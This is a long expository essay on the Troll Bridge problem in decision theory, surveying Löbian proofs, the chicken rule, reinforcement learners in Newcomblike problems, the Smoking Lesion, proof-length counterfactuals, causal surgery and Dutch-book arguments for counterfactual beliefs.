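An ordinary reinforcement learner has no theorem prover, so a proof can't stop it from crossing. Whether it learns to cross depends on its initial estimates. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) helps to explain why. It studies learners that estimate each action's value and increasingly favour the action with the highest estimate, in worlds where the payoff can depend on the agent's policy (the probabilities with which it takes each action) as well as on the action it takes. If such a learner keeps exploring and its estimates become accurate, any policy it settles on must be *ratifiable*, meaning that no other action would give a higher payoff, given that the agent follows that policy.

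At the bridge, crossing and staying are both ratifiable as exploration fades out, so the learner can settle into either. A ratifiable policy may not be a good one, however. In Newcomb's problem, Bell and colleagues find that the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, although an agent that always takes one box earns more. Garrabrant's exploring agent lost its large reward in the same way.

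More careful learners can also get stuck. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) notes that a Bayes-optimal agent avoids actions it believes to be dangerous, so it may never explore enough to correct a bias in its prior. Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and acts as if it were true, does explore enough in the environments the paper considers.

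*Musings on Exploration* argues that a troll who punishes exploration is unfair. Nearly every standard method for learning by trial and error has some feature that a troll could target, such as acting at random, deliberately overrating untried actions, or adding a bonus for the information an action would provide. The post at first exempts Thompson sampling, but after a reader's objection its author agrees that a troll could blow up the bridge whenever crossing wasn't the agent's top-ranked action. Randomised trials are one of the best ways to find out what causes what, and no one should expect a learner to do well in a world that sabotages those trials.

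This is a good defence of reinforcement learners. *Troll Bridge* makes a similar concession about a stricter troll, who lets an agent pass only if it has a history of successful crossings. No agent can build up that history, so every learner fails, but there is nothing wrong with its reasoning, since it should stop doing something that goes badly every time. The defence doesn't extend to an agent that has crossed safely for years and stops because of a proof, since its own experience was evidence for continuing to cross.

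Oesterheld and colleagues propose a theory in which an agent judges many hypotheses by experience. Each hypothesis recommends an action and predicts a reward. If a hypothesis keeps predicting more than the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing it, and may keep rejecting it only if the total shortfall between predicted and actual rewards in those tests keeps growing. The agent's own estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.

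Suppose the troll is the original one, who acts only if PA is inconsistent, and the payoffs are 1, 0.5 and 0. The hypothesis "cross, and you will get 1" holds in every test, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. After the last rejection, the agent expects a reward of 1, and since it is not allowed to overestimate, it has to cross on all but a vanishing fraction of days. The argument requires only that crossing in fact yields 1, whether or not PA can prove it.

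If the troll blows up the bridge during some of the tests, the rewards fall short of what the hypothesis promised, and the theory guarantees the agent an average reward of no more than 0.5, which it can get by staying. The paper accepts that randomising can help a learner but rejects it as a requirement of rationality, partly because the usual standard that calls for it can lead an agent to lower its own rewards.

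## Is the agent making a mistake?

Every step of the Troll Bridge proofs is valid, and PA does prove that crossing implies an explosion. If the agent is making a mistake, the mistake is using this theorem to predict what would happen if it crossed. Several commenters under *Troll Bridge* think the prediction is correct.

### What an observer would conclude

An observer who has read the agent's program and sees the agent step onto the bridge should infer that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion, because the program crosses only if PA is inconsistent. Since the agent has read the same program, one commenter holds that it reasons correctly about the kind of agent it is, even if the outcome looks bad. The commenter compares it to an agent that will act only once it is certain that its logic is consistent. That agent would never do anything, but it wouldn't be making an error, because the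 certainty it requires doesn't exist.

Another commenter accepts the observer's inference but thinks the agent shouldn't rely on it when deciding. The observer already knows that the agent is crossing and works back to what must be true for it to cross. The agent hasn't decided yet, so it needs to know what crossing would cause and should ignore anything else crossing would reveal. Demski agrees that this is the flaw in the agent's reasoning.

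*Third-person counterfactuals* distinguishes the two points of view. An agent uses a first-person counterfactual when deciding whether to do something, and a third-person counterfactual when judging whether another agent should have done it. The third-person question has two versions: whether a different agent would have done better in the same situation (the physical version), and whether the same agent would have done better by acting differently (the logical version).

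The answers differ at the bridge. A different agent, such as the program "return cross", would have collected 10. For the logical version, the post proposes that an action leads to an outcome if PA proves that the action implies the outcome and does not prove that the agent avoids the action. By this definition, crossing leads to the explosion, so the agent would have been worse off on the bridge and staying was its best option. The post warns that its definition sometimes gives answers that seem intuitively wrong, and this looks like such a case.

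### Control over arithmetic

Demski complains that the agent acts as if it could control whether PA is consistent. A commenter asks what "control" means here, and imagines an agent that jumps off a roof if and only if it can falsely prove that jumping is wise. It seems more natural to say that this agent's insanity makes it jump than that it chooses whether it is insane by choosing whether to jump. Similarly, another commenter says that the consistency of PA controls what the agent does at the bridge, not the other way round.

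Demski accepts this, and doesn't claim the agent has any opinion about causes. His complaint is the one CDT supporters make about EDT. An EDT agent chooses actions by what they imply, which amounts to treating correlation as causation, even if the agent wouldn't describe it that way.

One commenter accepts the charge but defends the agent. The commenter argues that PA would be inconsistent if someone saw a ball both stop and keep rolling, and likewise if the agent did something that its source code implies it won't do. An agent that reasons in PA can't rule this out, so it may as well say that PA's consistency depends on what it does. Demski replies that PA proves that the ball won't both stop and keep rolling, so an agent can be sure of this without trusting PA's consistency. But Demski doesn't directly object to the idea that an agent could make PA inconsistent by doing what PA proves it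 won't do. Demski objects indirectly that it is absurd to be certain that the bridge will collapse, especially if the only reason for thinking so is that one thinks so, and that agents that reason this way get poor results.

Philosophers face a similar choice when they ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently in a deterministic world. The past and the laws of nature settle what the person does, so a different act seems to require a different past or a broken law. According to *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, many philosophers think that accepting either consequence creates problems for CDT. The post discusses Gallow's (2023) attempt to avoid both and expresses doubt that it succeeds.

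At the bridge, the agent's code and the consistency of PA together imply that the agent stays. To suppose that it crosses, we have to give up one of them. The agent keeps its code fixed and supposes that PA is inconsistent. Someone who says that the agent could just walk across keeps PA consistent and supposes that the agent departs from its code. Logic alone doesn't determine which to keep, so a valid proof doesn't establish whether the agent is answering the right question.

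Demski's complaint about circularity doesn't depend on this choice. The agent thinks crossing is bad because crossing would be a sign of bad reasoning, but crossing would be such a sign only because the agent thinks it is bad.

Not all circular arguments are faulty. A commenter imagines a bridge that is safe if and only if PA proves that it is safe. "The bridge is safe" is then a Henkin sentence, so PA proves it by Löb's theorem, and the agent is right to cross. Another reader answers that this proof isn't about the agent's action, so it isn't an example of the disputed reasoning. FairBot is a better example in defence of circular arguments. Two copies of FairBot cooperate because of a proof about their own actions, and both benefit. A ban on all self-fulfilling proofs would also rule out this proof.

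### The queen sacrifice

Demski uses chess to show what is wrong with the circular reasoning. Suppose a player can force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. The player reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next moves. The player concludes that the checkmate would probably fail, and decides not to endanger the queen. Demski says this is backwards, because a player should work out what a move leads to before judging whether it is a poor move.

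The critic who asked about the roof replies that a weak player is right to distrust queen sacrifices. Demski agrees, but objects to counting the imagined move as extra evidence that the player is weak and then using that evidence against the move.

The critic then describes a player who should do that. The player's skill varies from day to day because three parts of the player's mind vote on each move, and the weights of their votes are unknown. One part likes moving big pieces, another plays good chess, and the third is a strategist that takes the other two into account.

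Moves A and B both start a gambit that the good chess player would win 80% of the time if it played alone, compared with 75% for move C. The lover of big pieces would ruin the gambit if it had enough weight. It gives no support to A, a little to B and full support to C. If A wins the vote, it does so without help from the lover of big pieces, which suggests that the gambit is less likely to be ruined. If B wins, the lover of big pieces may have decided the vote, and it is likely to ruin the gambit later. So the strategist should vote for A and against B, although the good chess player likes both equally.

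Demski concedes that it makes sense to expect further bad moves after a move that looks bad, and that if the agent at the bridge is doing the same thing, its reasoning makes sense too. But Demski maintains that the inference fails if the move looks bad *only* because of the bad moves expected to follow it. Demski has no natural example of a player who would reason this way.

Under this distinction, Demski is willing to count the proof-based agent's reasoning as sensible. The agent can't prove that the bridge is safe and never takes unproven risks, so it has an independent reason to think that it would cross only if something had gone wrong. The agent that uses probabilities has no such reason, because it could have crossed as a calculated risk. Demski therefore considers its reasoning completely circular.

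The calculation behind the agent's certainty supports this verdict. The agent has independent grounds for believing that the fault would make it cross, because its chicken rule guarantees this. But to conclude that crossing would reveal the fault, it also needs to know the probability that it would cross without the fault. In the chess example, the strategist can estimate the corresponding probability from the other parts' preferences. At the bridge, the probability depends on whether the agent thinks crossing is a good idea, which is what it is trying to find out. The Löbian proof sets the probability to zero, and nothing else known about the bridge or the troll supports that value.

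### The Smoking Lesion

EDT faced a similar accusation long before the Troll Bridge problem. *Smoking Lesion* describes a problem in which smoking is strongly correlated with lung cancer but doesn't cause it. Instead, a genetic lesion tends to cause both. Both among people with the lesion and among people without it, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers. Someone who enjoys smoking is deciding whether to smoke. A CDT agent smokes, because smoking does no harm. On the usual account, an EDT agent abstains, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion.

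*Troll Bridge* compares the two problems on five points:

| | Smoking Lesion | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Possible internal fault | A genetic lesion | Inconsistent logic |
| Effect of the fault on the choice | Makes smoking more likely | Makes the agent cross |
| Harm associated with the fault | Cancer | An explosion |
| Reasoning that stops the agent | Smokers tend to have the lesion | A Löbian proof that crossing ends in an explosion |
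| Common intuition | The agent should smoke | The agent should not expect an explosion |

The comparison works because both agents evaluate an action by adding it to what they know and seeing what follows, as if they had observed themselves taking it. But smoking is the better choice whether or not the agent has the lesion, so a CDT agent smokes however likely the lesion is. Crossing is the better choice only if there is no fault, so even an agent that treated the fault as beyond its control would have to weigh the risk, and it would be right not to cross if the explosion were bad enough.

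Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion", out of dissatisfaction with the older problem's setup. *tobytrem's Shortform* explains one difficulty. The lesion has to be able to influence the decision, but a pure CDT agent always smokes and a pure EDT agent never does, with or without the lesion. If everyone used the same one of these theories, smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. If only this agent uses it, the agent has no reason to apply other people's statistics to itself. Troll Bridge avoids this difficulty because the link between crossing and the fault follows from the agent's own code, not from population statistics.

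EDT also has two well-known defences against the Smoking Lesion. The tickle defence is that the agent can notice its urge to smoke before it decides. *The Smoking Lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* gives a simple version, in which cancer correlates with enjoying smoking. Someone who already knows they enjoy it learns nothing more about their cancer risk from lighting a cigarette, so EDT recommends smoking. The ratification defence requires an agent to choose only an option it would still endorse after learning it had chosen it. An agent that learned it was going to abstain would conclude that it probably didn't have the lesion, and would then prefer to smoke.

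Stephen Casper's *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* explains that both defences fail if the correlation is perfect. Suppose an infallible predictor tells the agent that it either has the lesion and will smoke, or doesn't have the lesion and won't smoke. Knowing about its urges no longer helps, because smoking would still prove that it has the lesion. The agent would also endorse abstaining after learning that it was going to abstain. The blackmail case, in which an EDT agent pays the blackmailer, has the same structure.

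The correlation at the bridge is also perfect, since crossing and the fault are provably equivalent. Suppose the agent could inspect itself before deciding and see that it didn't have the fault, which is the closest equivalent here to noticing an urge. It had given crossing a positive probability only in the case where it had the fault, so the probability of crossing would now be zero and the expected utility of crossing would be undefined. The agent would know that the bridge was safe, but EDT would still give it no reason to cross.

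Ratification has the same problem. If the agent learned that it was going to stay, it could infer that there was no fault. To regret its choice, it would have to imagine crossing while still assuming there was no fault, but it assigns zero probability to crossing without a fault. Demski has defended EDT against objections of this kind elsewhere, and says those defences work for the queen sacrifice but not for Troll Bridge.

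### Is the problem fair?

The agent's defenders can also blame the troll. Every decision theory does badly in some world, and *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* gives the example of "mind police" who destroy any agent that uses a particular theory. An agent that loses in such a world hasn't necessarily made a mistake. But the original troll never destroys anyone, because PA is consistent. The agent misses out on 10 because it refuses to cross.

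Whether the problem is fair also depends on what counts as a dumb reason to cross. One reader suggests that crossing is dumb if PA proves that it ends badly. A troll that used this definition would defeat every agent that expects staying to be worth more than −10, whatever counterfactuals it uses. If PA proved that crossing ended badly, anyone who crossed would be doing so for a dumb reason, and the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that crossing ends badly.

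Demski objects that this definition assumes agents should judge actions by what PA proves about them, which is the point in dispute. Demski would instead fit the definition to the theory being tested, so that the theory's own supporters would agree that the reason was dumb. For an agent that decides by proofs, relying on an inconsistent PA seems a good candidate for such a reason.

Some supporters of proof-based decision theory reject even this. They think it makes perfect sense for the agent to believe that its action controls whether PA is consistent, so they call the problem unfair. Demski says that whether Troll Bridge counts against proof-based decision theory depends almost entirely on whether the agent's belief is unreasonable.

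*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* offers two tests of a real Troll Bridge. The agent must refuse to cross whatever its starting beliefs, and there must still be a sense that it has a way out, if only it would take it. We can apply both tests to the trolls discussed so far, along with one that punishes every departure from EDT:

| The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses | Refusal whatever the starting beliefs? | A way out? |
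|---|---|---|
| because of inconsistent logic | Yes | Yes |
| as an experiment (for a reinforcement learner) | No | Yes |
| without a history of successful crossings | Yes | No |
| for any reason that departs from EDT | Yes | No |

The last troll matters because an agent might cross by giving up EDT and using counterfactuals that differ from its conditional expectations. One could then design a troll to punish that difference. Demski answers that such a troll would blow up the bridge under any agent that doesn't follow EDT, and agents that do follow it don't cross anyway. No one could cross safely, so everyone should stay, and refusing to cross would no longer be a sign of bad reasoning.

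The second test does not settle the dispute about the original troll, though. The agent has a way out in the sense that another program could cross safely, but a defender can reply that *this* program crosses only if PA is inconsistent, so the way out isn't available to it. The test therefore relies on the physical version of the third-person question. That version is reasonable for deciding which program to build, since a designer can choose the program but not whether PA is consistent. By that standard, a designer would prefer an agent that crosses.

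### Accepting or defying a proof

Casper presents the agent's predicament as a dilemma. If someone shows an agent a proof that it will take a certain action, should the agent accept the proof and take the action, or be willing to defy the proof?

If the agent always accepts a proof that it will take an action, the proof leads it to take that action. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists for any action, including taking the five-dollar bill. *Pitfalls with Proofs*, Casper's introduction for non-specialists, compares this to a back door through which anyone could manipulate the agent by choosing which proof to show it. An agent that accepts proofs needn't contradict itself, because after accepting a proof of one action, it can reject proofs of incompatible ones.

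If the agent is willing to defy the proof, it is in effect following the chicken rule. The rule prevents the spurious proofs from existing, so a consistent agent never has to defy one. But this willingness also exposes the agent to the troll.

A reader of *Pitfalls with Proofs* objects that the agent has no choice to make, because either the proof is valid and the agent will take the action, or the proof is flawed and shows nothing. Casper replies that what the agent *would* do if it saw a proof still matters, because that disposition helps determine which proofs exist.

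Giving up the chicken rule would be worse than failing to cross one bridge, because the rule guards against spurious proofs, which Demski points out are a much more common danger than trolls. Giving it up wouldn't even ensure that the agent crosses, since an agent without the rule can also decide against crossing a bridge that has no troll.

An agent is either willing to defy such a proof or not, so in that sense the dilemma has no third option. But being willing to defy the proof isn't enough to make an agent fail at the bridge. The argument also requires the agent to find the proof about crossing, believe it completely, and value crossing by what the proof implies, so an agent might escape if any of these conditions fails.

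A commenter on *Troll Bridge* suggests that the agent could avoid finding the proof by telling itself that it is generally reasonable, concluding that it will be fine, and not thinking any further. Demski replies that ordinary EDT has to finish calculating its expectations before it acts, so this agent would need some other theory to tell it when to stop. The proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early, when its other conclusions are still unreliable. If it wrongly decided that some line of thought was harmful, it would have no way to correct itself.

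The commenter also suggests letting the agent erase the proof from its beliefs. Demski describes a predictor who rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent has discovered the scheme. An agent that discovers the scheme and then erases that knowledge still faces the punishment but no longer knows how to avoid it.

Alternatively, the agent could be slow to believe the proof, as it is with the capped market that *Passing Troll Bridge* describes.

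A reader of *Pitfalls with Proofs* asks whether the agent could solve this by admitting that it is fallible, so that a proof that it will act implies only a 99.9% chance that it does. Casper accepts that this can block the proofs but finds it ad hoc. Another reader replies that it is realistic, because even an agent that intends to follow its rules exactly should expect an occasional random failure. This works against the original troll. An agent that might cross by accident can imagine crossing without the fault, and if accidents are much more likely than the fault, it should expect to cross safely. But crossing by accident is no better a reason than crossing as an experiment, so a troll that punishes both would bring the problem back.

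The remaining option is to deny that the agent should evaluate crossing by what the proof implies. Casper recommends this option, which keeps the chicken rule's protection against spurious proofs. The agent could believe that crossing implies an explosion and still reach a different conclusion about what would happen if it crossed.

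## What should replace provable implication as a counterfactual?

An agent that believes "crossing implies an explosion" and still expects to cross safely must get that expectation from something other than provable implication. But the agent can't ignore provable implications altogether. In Newcomb's problem, PA proves that the closed box is full if the agent takes only that box, and the agent needs this fact to choose well. At the bridge, PA proves in much the same way that PA is inconsistent if the agent crosses. A good replacement has to keep the first implication and drop the second, which the agent would do better to disregard.

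### The shortest proof

At a workshop in 2015, Scott Garrabrant conjectured that the lengths of proofs could separate serious counterfactuals from silly ones:

**If the shortest proof of "A → B" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "A → not B", then B is what would really happen if A were true.**

When PA can prove that A is false, it proves both "A implies B" and "A implies not B", so provability alone can't show which is the right counterfactual. Proof length might. In the five-and-ten problem, "taking the 10 yields 10" follows in a few lines from the world's code, whereas "taking the 10 yields 0" needs a longer proof that goes through the agent's reasoning. Garrabrant conjectured that the conditional with the shorter proof describes what would really happen, but left this informal because nobody had a definition of "what would really happen". Most people at the workshop thought the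 conjecture had to be wrong, but they couldn't at first find a counterexample, and they nicknamed it the "Trolljecture".

Eisenstat then found one. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* uses two programs equivalent to these:

```
def U():                    # the world
    if A() == 2:       return 5
    if PA proves ⊥:    return 0
    return 10

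def A():                    # the agent
    if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10":   return 1
    else:                                return 2
```

This is the Troll Bridge problem with different payoffs, where action 1 is crossing. PA is consistent, so we would expect action 1 to yield 10. But PA proves that it yields 0. A slightly shortened version of the proof goes like this:

1. Suppose the agent takes action 1 and doesn't get 0. By the world's code, it gets 10 and PA is consistent.
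2. The agent takes action 1 only if its search succeeds, so PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10".
3. PA can verify that this proof exists and that the agent responds to it by taking action 1. So PA proves A() = 1.
4. PA therefore proves U() = 10. The world pays 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is inconsistent, which contradicts step 1.
6. So if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. PA can carry out this whole argument.

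PA can't prove the opposite conditional, that action 1 yields something other than 0, because it can't rule out its own inconsistency. If PA were inconsistent, the agent's search would succeed, and the agent would take action 1 and get 0. The wrong conditional has a short proof and the opposite one has none, so the wrong one counts as a legitimate counterfactual under the conjecture. The conjecture also implies that PA would have been inconsistent if the agent had taken action 1.

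The result holds even if the rival conditional has a proof. Suppose the agent searches only proofs of up to n characters. PA can then prove "A() = 1 → U() = 10" with a proof that traces the whole search, shows that it fails, and concludes that the agent doesn't take action 1. This proof must be longer than n characters, because the agent would have found a shorter one and acted on it. The proof of the wrong conditional is still far shorter, because its length grows only with the logarithm of n.

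Eisenstat has an answer for anyone who thinks our intuitions about such a strange world are unreliable. Step 2 infers from the agent's action that its search succeeded. Since the search causes the action, this inference goes from effect to cause, which is valid logic but isn't how we work out what an action would bring about. Even someone with no firm intuition that action 1 would yield 10 should be surprised by a counterfactual that is certain of 0.

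Under the conjecture, crossing the bridge still means certain disaster. According to *Troll Bridge*, the problem was originally meant as an argument against counterfactuals based on proof length.

### Adding consistency as a premise

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to save the idea by adding a statement we believe to the premises. In Eisenstat's example, the premises are PA, "PA is consistent" and "A() = 1". They contradict each other, so they prove everything, and the method compares the lengths of the proofs. A statement scores close to 1 if it has a short proof and only a much longer refutation. "U() = 10" follows almost immediately from the world's code, while "U() = 0" seems to need a longer proof that uses Gödel's second theorem, so the method favours 10. The same comparison favours a safe crossing at the bridge.

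The method works best when the contradiction is hard to reach. A mathematician can reason sensibly about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because the proof is so long.

The post offers this only as a third-person counterfactual and makes no claim about agents that use it to decide. I also think the proposal relies mostly on the added premise, which assumes that PA stays consistent while the agent's behaviour varies. A theory of counterfactuals was supposed to establish that. An update at the top of the post reports that Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too.

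Proof length is an unreliable way to tell genuine consequences from spurious ones. It partly measures how much computation a statement involves, which has little to do with whether the outcome depends on the action. In cousin_it's example, the world runs a long computation before paying out the 10, so the genuine consequence can have a long proof while a spurious one has a short proof.

A later post, *Counterfactual Induction*, builds a market that prices statements in impossible worlds. The value of a statement under the assumption A depends on how hard the statement is to refute from A, compared with how hard A itself is to refute. The post argues that this is closer to ordinary thinking than conditional probability is. For example, someone who wonders how a shock to Estonia's lumber supply would affect pencil prices imagines the shock and follows its effects, rather than dividing one probability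 by another.

The resulting values don't always behave like probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four events will happen, and every statement of the form "one of these events will happen" has the value ½, whether it lists one, two or three of them. Under any probability distribution, the prices of the four statements that list three events add up to 3, because each event appears in three of them, but their values add up to only 2. If the market used those prices, a trader could sell one share in each statement and gain 1 for certain. To avoid this, the market has to let the price of "one of these events will happen" be less than the sum of the prices of the listed events.

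This market doesn't seem to help at the bridge. It was designed for suppositions that contradict the axioms, but PA can't refute "the agent crosses". When a supposition is consistent with the axioms, the market assigns 0 to anything that the supposition and the axioms together refute. PA and "the agent crosses" together refute a safe crossing, so the market assigns 0 to it.

### Cutting the link between reasons and actions

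Eisenstat compares the backwards step to something that CDT forbids by using graph surgery to cut the links between an action and its causes.

At the bridge, PA's consistency affects both what the troll does and whether the agent crosses, through the agent's proof search or its chicken rule. To evaluate crossing by surgery, we cut the link from PA's consistency to the agent's action, set the action to "cross", and leave PA's consistency as it was. The agent then crosses if the chance that PA is inconsistent is small enough given the harm at stake. The Löbian proof no longer affects the choice, because its step from "the agent crosses" to "something in its reasoning made it cross" uses the link we cut.

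An agent that acts only on proofs would still wade because it couldn't prove that the bridge was safe, but it would no longer be certain of an explosion.

A commenter under *Troll Bridge* suggests building causation into logic. Whoever defines an agent would mark which implications in its circuitry run from cause to effect, and the agent would accept only proofs that its action *causes* a certain utility. We could then say that the agent stays off the bridge because its logic is sound. But somebody has to supply the markings, and they can't be based on which statement becomes true first, because "PA is consistent" and "this program returns 'cross'" are both statements of arithmetic.

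### Conditionals with impossible antecedents

If a program returns "stay", it is mathematically impossible for that program to return "cross". A conditional with an impossible premise is called a counterpossible. Some counterpossibles make good sense. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give the example of P = NP, roughly the claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. We can imagine how the internet's cryptography would fail if P = NP were true, and this reasoning would still seem right after someone proved that P ≠ NP. Formal logic doesn't support this judgement, because a falsehood implies everything.

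The graphical approach tries to extend causal surgery to logical facts by giving the agent's program its own node. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs, both actions depend on this node. Setting it to "cooperate" makes both players cooperate, for a payoff of 2 each, and setting it to "defect" gives each a payoff of 1, so the agent cooperates. In Newcomb's problem, the node controls both the prediction and the choice, so the agent takes one box.

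Drawing such a graph is hard. The agent has to recognise which physical processes run its program, even if someone has rewritten the program in another language or disguised it. Finding exact copies isn't enough. Suppose an opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. In the graph, the opponent's action should then depend on both the agent's program and a source of randomness, even though the opponent contains no exact copy of the agent's decision.

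Even with the nodes in place, we need a rule for how a change to one logical fact affects the others. If the agent's output changes, the output of the program "do what the agent does 80% of the time" should clearly change too. It is less clear what should happen to a program that correlates with the agent without referring to it, or to one that uses a rough model of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein have no general rule for this and aren't sure that one exists.

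The bridge problem depends on such a rule. When we change the program's output, a predictor's calculation should change with it, but PA's consistency should not. We can't separate the two by time, because the predictor fills the box before the agent chooses. We also can't separate them by what PA proves, because PA connects both to the agent's action. A person who draws the graph by hand can get both cases right only if they already know which connections matter.

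### Breaking a law in order to act differently

If someone in a deterministic world had acted differently, either the past would have been different or a law of nature would have been broken. David Lewis accepts the broken law in his influential account, which McNamara discusses in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*. On his account, the most similar world in which you choose differently shares our past until just before your choice, when a small "miracle" occurs that serves the same purpose as cutting a link in a graph.

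The alternative is a *backtracking* counterfactual, which revises the past to explain the act. Suppose Fred stands at the edge of a high roof and then steps back from the edge. It seems true that he would have died if he had jumped. But a friend who knows that Fred isn't suicidal might reply that he would have jumped only if there had been a net, so he would have lived. The agent at the bridge reasons like the friend. It would cross only if PA were inconsistent, so it concludes that crossing would end in an explosion.

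Lewis argues that backtracking counterfactuals don't describe what an act would cause, so CDT normally excludes them. But relying on miracles creates its own problem, which Arif Ahmed illustrates with a choice between two bets. Let L be a statement of the deterministic laws, and suppose you are almost certain that L is true. One bet pays $1 if L is true, and the other pays $1 if L is false. You should obviously bet on L. Suppose you do, and you win. On Lewis's account, if you had bet against L instead, a miracle would have occurred and L would have been false, so you would have won that bet too. CDT therefore permits you to bet against laws that you are almost sure of. McNamara responds with a version of CDT in which the relevant counterfactuals depend more on context.

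Surgery on logical facts has the same problem. To suppose that the program crosses while PA stays consistent, we must also suppose that the program departs from its own code. If crossing also meant betting that the program would depart from its code, the agent would expect to win the bet. A full account would need to specify which truths fail in the imagined case and what else fails as a result. Soares and Fallenstein raise these questions but don't answer them.

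### Counterfactuals as subjective beliefs

Demski was sceptical of CDT as a solution to the Troll Bridge problem for a long time, because nobody could say what the correct logical counterfactuals were. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* abandons the search for them and suggests that a few axioms could constrain counterfactual beliefs while leaving a great deal of freedom. Probability theory works the same way. It requires a person's beliefs to fit together, so the probabilities of rain and no rain tomorrow must add up to one, but it doesn't determine how likely rain is.

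Write C(A|B) for "A would be true if B were true". The main axiom is:

C(A|B) and B → A

If A would be true were B true, and B is in fact true, then A must be true as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* calls this principle modus ponens and gives an example: if George were caught, he would face years in prison; he has been caught; so he faces years in prison. Most theorists accept the principle for simple counterfactuals. In decision theory, it makes a counterfactual testable, because an agent that believes crossing would yield 10 can cross and check whether it gets 10.

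The Löbian proof fails because the axioms don't include the reverse step, from a proof of "B → A" to C(A|B). Suppose PA proves that crossing ends in an explosion. An EDT agent would then value crossing at −h, so it could cross only because of its chicken rule. An agent with separate counterfactuals can still value crossing at 10 and cross because that looks best. This isn't a dumb reason, so the troll lets it pass. The proof's conclusion would then be false, so PA can't show that the conclusion is true if it is provable, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

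This agent doesn't need a chicken rule. The rule was there to keep conditional expectations well defined, but C(A|B) makes sense even if the agent is certain that B is false.

Demski doubts that any agent can cross the bridge if it evaluates actions by adding them to what it knows. "Crossing implies an explosion" and "I cross" together imply an explosion, and almost every system of reasoning accepts that inference.

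### The Dutch-book argument

Demski nevertheless rejects this permissive theory because it allows an agent's counterfactual expectations to differ from its conditional ones. Demski argues that any such agent is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent accepts even though together they guarantee a loss.

This simplified example ignores any effect of the bets on the agent's choice. In Demski's small version of Newcomb's problem, one box contains $1, and the other contains $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that second box. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it will take only the second box. Its conditional expectation for doing so is $10. But if it treats the contents as fixed, as ordinary CDT does, its counterfactual expectation is $5, since the box has a 50% chance of being full.

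Before the agent decides, a bookmaker sells it a ticket for $9. The ticket pays whatever the agent finds in the $10 box if it takes only that box, and refunds the $9 if it takes both. Judged by conditional expectation, the ticket is worth more than $9. When the agent is about to choose, the bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for $6 if the agent takes one box. The agent now values the ticket counterfactually, at $5, and agrees to sell. It loses $3 if it takes one box. It breaks even if it takes both, but the bookmaker can add a small side bet that makes it lose money in that case too.

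Eisenstat originally presented the Troll Bridge problem as an argument for CDT and favoured something like the permissive theory, but later came to accept the Dutch-book argument. One reader of *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* asks why an agent should care about being exploitable if nobody in its environment can make these trades. Demski admits this is a weakness, but trusts such arguments because they often lead to properties that are attractive for other reasons.

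### Agreement in fact, disagreement in a hypothesis

The Dutch-book argument requires counterfactual and conditional expectations to agree, but the bridge problem requires them to differ. Demski's solution to this apparent conflict is that they should agree in every situation the agent actually meets but may differ inside a hypothesis.

Suppose the conditional and counterfactual expectations are both 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. They agree, so a bookmaker has no difference to exploit. The Löbian argument starts from the assumption that PA proves crossing ends in an explosion. The conditional expectation of crossing would then fall to −10, because it must be consistent with logic, but the counterfactual expectation would stay at 10. The agent would therefore cross and get 10, so the argument fails. Since it yields no proof of an explosion, the conditional expectation never has to fall.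 The two expectations differ only in a case that doesn't arise, much as an agent with a chicken rule never has to defy a proof.

So far, however, the two expectations agree only because we set them equal. We can't add an axiom that they are always equal, because the counterfactual would then also follow the conditional inside the hypothesis. Demski wants them to converge through experience instead. If they disagreed about crossing for long, an agent that values information would sometimes cross to find out which was right, provided it cared enough about the future and didn't fear a catastrophe.

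### Why experience may not be enough

Demski tests this idea on the $1 and $10 version of Newcomb's problem, repeated many times, with a logical inductor supplying the counterfactual expectations. Some traders in its market, the physical traders, hold the prediction fixed, as CDT does. If p is the probability that the agent takes one box, they value one-boxing at 10p and two-boxing at 1 + 10p. Others, the logical traders, treat the prediction as depending on the choice, so they value one-boxing at 10 and two-boxing at 1.

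Suppose the physical traders control the prices and p is ½, so one-boxing is priced at 5 and two-boxing at 6. The logical traders are right about whichever action the agent takes, but that doesn't guarantee they get rich. If the agent takes one box and finds $10, the price of "what one-boxing would yield" rises to 10, as it should. The traders have also learned that the box was full, so the price of "what two-boxing would have yielded" rises from 6 to 11. Nobody can check that figure, because the agent didn't take both boxes.

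The table shows what the logical traders gain or lose on one share of each kind. The last two rows are for bets that are refunded if the agent doesn't take the action in question.

| Trade | Agent takes one box | Agent takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Buy one-boxing at 5, no refund | +5 | −5 |
| Sell two-boxing at 6, no refund | −5 | +5 |
| Buy one-boxing at 5, with refund | +5 | 0 |
| Sell two-boxing at 6, with refund | 0 | +5 |

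The logical traders' gains and losses cancel out without refunds, but with refunds they gain 5 whatever the agent does. So the permissive theory may let the physical traders control the market forever, and the agent would keep taking both boxes.

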